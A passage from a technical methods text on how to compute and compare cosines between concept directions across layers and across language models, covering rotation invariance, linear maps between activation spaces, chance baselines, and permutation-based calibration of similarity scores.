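To report one cosine per pair of concepts, researchers have to combine layers. Kocielnik and colleagues compute a cosine in each layer and average the results. The alternative is to average each concept's vectors over the layers and then take a single cosine. In their data, the two results differed by a factor of about eight. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the gap to both directions rotating from layer to layer. Comparing the directions within a layer cancels the rotation, while averaging first combines nearly perpendicular vectors from different layers and loses the relationship between the concepts.

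Rotation alone wouldn't produce this gap. Let $a_l$ and $b_l$ be unit vectors with cosine $c$ in each of $L$ layers, and suppose that vectors from different layers are perpendicular. The sums over layers have dot product $Lc$ and squared length $L$ each, so their cosine is

$$\frac{Lc}{\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{L}} = c ,$$

the same as the average within layers.

A gap appears if each direction overlaps with its own versions in other layers but not with the other direction's versions. The sums then become longer while their dot product stays at $Lc$, so their cosine falls. With nine layers spaced two apart and the decay that Kocielnik and colleagues measured, it falls by a factor of at most about 2.6.

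Changes of sign could account for the rest, because Kocielnik and colleagues average absolute cosines. If a pair has a cosine of 0.4 in half of the layers and −0.4 in the other half, their average is 0.4, but averaging the vectors before taking the cosine gives about 0. Signed cosines for each layer would reveal this pattern, which neither number shows.

### Models with no coordinates in common

Separately trained models don't share coordinates. Coordinate 788 has massive activations in Llama-3.1-8B, but it has no particular connection to coordinate 788 in Qwen2.5-7B. If two models have different numbers of coordinates, the dot product between their concept directions is undefined. If they have the same number, one could rotate the second model's residual stream and adjust its weights to compensate, giving the cosine any value from −1 to 1 without changing the model's output.

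For example, suppose model A has a truth direction of (1, 0) and an honesty direction of (0.3, 0.95). Model B is the same model with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so its truth direction is (0, 1) and its honesty direction is (−0.95, 0.3). The cosine between the two truth directions is 0, although the models work identically. The cosine between truth and honesty is 0.3 in both models.

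Researchers can compare models by making a table of the cosines among the same concepts in each one. The synthetic hint vectors of Nguyen and colleagues allow a small comparison of this kind, because they come from the same templates and from a middle layer of each model.

| Pair of hints | Gemma-3 4B | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, metadata | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Professor, grader | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
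| Professor, insider tip | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Metadata, grader | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Metadata, insider tip | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Grader, insider tip | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

Across the six pairs, the cosines correlate at 0.99 between the two Gemma models and at 0.37 between either Gemma model and Qwen. The Gemma models therefore arrange the four hints in nearly the same way. Their main similarity to Qwen is that the metadata and grader hints are the closest pair in all three models. The agreement may come partly from the templates, because two similar texts will probably produce similar activations in any model.

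The six cosines between four vectors are not independent observations. A permutation test accounts for this dependence by reassigning the concept names in one table, moving rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation. Four concepts allow only 24 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether directions that move the same kind of output are more similar to each other. They had two directions for behaviour and five for self-report, which allow 21 assignments. The real assignment gave the largest separation in every model, so the p-value was about 0.05 each time, the smallest possible with 21 assignments. They warn against treating these p-values as evidence. The separation was 0.35 in Qwen and 0.53 in Llama. Ten concepts would allow about 3.6 million assignments.

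The order of the cosines can be the same across models even when their sizes differ. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, in all four models, the direction for an instruction to take maximum risk was closer to the direction for "turn over many cards" than to the direction for a stated intention to take risks. The cosine between the two risk directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. This range is compatible with the regression result that which language model was used explained only 0.6% of the variation, because the model term measures a shift that affects all pairs alike.

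### Fitting a map between models

A researcher can compute a cosine between directions from two models by first fitting a linear map between their activations. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, puts the centred activations in the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and finds the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|XW - Y\|^2$. A difference direction $v_A$ from the first model becomes $W^\top v_A$ in the second model's coordinates, where it can be compared with $v_B$. A probe direction transforms by the inverse transpose of this map, $W^{-1}$, as in any change of coordinates.

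The texts used to fit the map must be separate from those used to compute the directions. If the map's texts include the same true and false statements, it will learn to match the two truth contrasts, and the cosine will be high by construction. A map between two 4,096-dimensional models also has 16.8 million entries to estimate. Restricting it to rotations halves the number of free values and leaves cosines within each model unchanged.

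A high cosine after mapping can still be uninformative, because a map that fits well will bring most directions close to their counterparts, including those for concepts such as tense or sentence length. A cosine of 0.8 for truth would mean little if unrelated concepts also reached 0.8.

### Models derived from the same weights

Base and chat versions of a model start with the same coordinates, as do full-precision and quantised copies. There is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to rotate the whole residual stream, so cosines between directions from the two versions are usually meaningful without a map. One can check this with a concept that fine-tuning shouldn't have affected. If the direction for plural nouns has a cosine of 0.95 between the two versions and the refusal direction has 0.6, the refusal direction has probably changed. If both have 0.6, the coordinates may have drifted or the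 estimates may be noisy.

Quantisation involves rounding rather than further training, so drift is less of a concern, and Varshney could use split-half agreement as the reference. Base and chat models also differ at the end of the prompt, where only the chat model has learned to start its reply after the special tokens. A direction from that position may therefore reflect different computations in the two models. Taking activations from the tokens of the request itself avoids much of this problem.

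### The same 0.3 in two models

Comparing cosines computed within each model doesn't require a map between the models' activation spaces, but the same cosine can mean different things in different models. Suppose the refusal and harmfulness directions have a cosine of 0.3 in both OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models have 4,096 coordinates, so the isotropic baseline is the same, and 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero in each.

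The measured baselines differ greatly. In one setting, Reblitz-Richardson found participation ratios of 43 for OLMo and 1.5 for Llama. In that setting, the typical chance cosine in OLMo is 0.15, and about 5% of chance pairs have cosines beyond ±0.3. In Llama, about 72% of chance pairs are beyond ±0.3 if 82% of the variance lies along one axis and the rest is spread thinly.

Standardising would bring the participation ratios to 94 and 89, so a cosine of 0.3 would be almost three standard deviations from zero in both models. But standardising would also change the observed cosines, so they would have to be recomputed before being compared.

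Estimation noise can also differ between models. With the same number of texts and the same total distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations per coordinate, κ is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Suppose two concepts have a true cosine of 0.6 in both models, and κ is 4 for each concept in the first model and 2 in the second, which has twice as many dimensions. The expected estimates of the cosine are then 0.4 and 0.3.

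Park and colleagues' correction for comparing models suits activations, because their chance cosines average far above zero. The chance cosines of difference directions average about zero, so the correction has almost no effect on them, and their spread needs adjusting instead.

The steering results of Kocielnik and colleagues show that adjusting for spread can also fail. On the card game, scaling by the spread from random vectors reduced the ratio between the most and least responsive models from 9.8 to 1.9. On the questionnaire about risky activities, it raised the ratio from 4.2 to 5.7, because the models that responded most to random vectors weren't those that responded most to the real vectors. Dividing a cosine by the typical chance cosine could fail similarly, especially in a model like Llama, where chance cosines are far from normally distributed. The share of chance pairs with a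 larger absolute cosine is a safer measure.

### Calibration by permutation

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a general way to calibrate similarity scores between models. They were testing a claim that models become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and the other text. The evidence came partly from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the activations of two models on the same $n$ inputs:

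$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F} .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the two models are unrelated, each entry of $X^\top Y$ is close to zero, but the squares of all $d_x d_y$ entries add up. For isotropic activations with $d$ dimensions in each model, the expected score is about $d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated 4,096-dimensional models would score about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs, so wider models can appear more alike.

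To correct this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of $Y$, which breaks the pairing between the models' inputs, and recompute the score, 200 times in their simulations. They take the 95th percentile of the shuffled and observed scores as a threshold $\tau$ and report

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

for scores with a maximum of 1.

Depth causes a second problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score is larger by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers, recompute the whole table of scores and take its maximum each time. Calibrating each pair first and then taking the maximum still gives inflated scores.

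Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry therefore came from the models' width and depth. Capability's correlation with a measure of whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both models stayed near 0.85.

The recipe has to be changed for a cosine between two concept directions in one model. The texts for the two concepts are usually unpaired, and a difference of means doesn't depend on the order of the texts, so shuffling rows within a class has no effect. The equivalent is to shuffle the concept labels. This gives the shuffled-label baseline, which has known weaknesses, such as a very wide distribution when one axis dominates. More dimensions also raise the chance level of CKA but lower the chance level of a cosine in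 an isotropic space.

The correction for searching over layers still applies when searching over pairs of layers. Suppose the typical chance cosine is 0.1 and a researcher reports the largest absolute cosine among all 1,024 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model. If the pairs were independent, this value would be about 0.34 by chance alone. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower. A permutation test accounts for this similarity if each round uses the same shuffled labels in every layer and records the largest absolute cosine.

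The original shuffle also works for a map fitted to pairs of texts. A researcher can shuffle the pairing, refit the map and recompute the cosine between the mapped direction and its counterpart. This tests whether the map carries real information about the direction, but to separate truth from tense or sentence length, the researcher still has to map those directions too.

The rescaled score is less useful for cosines. With Reblitz-Richardson's 95th percentiles of chance cosines as thresholds (0.26 in OLMo and 0.90 in Llama), a cosine of 0.3 becomes $(0.30 - 0.26)/(1 - 0.26) = 0.05$ in OLMo and 0 in Llama. The 0 means only that 0.3 is ordinary for Llama's raw activations, and the two directions could still be closely related. The formula also turns every negative cosine into 0, so a researcher studying opposed directions would have to apply it to the absolute value and report the sign separately.
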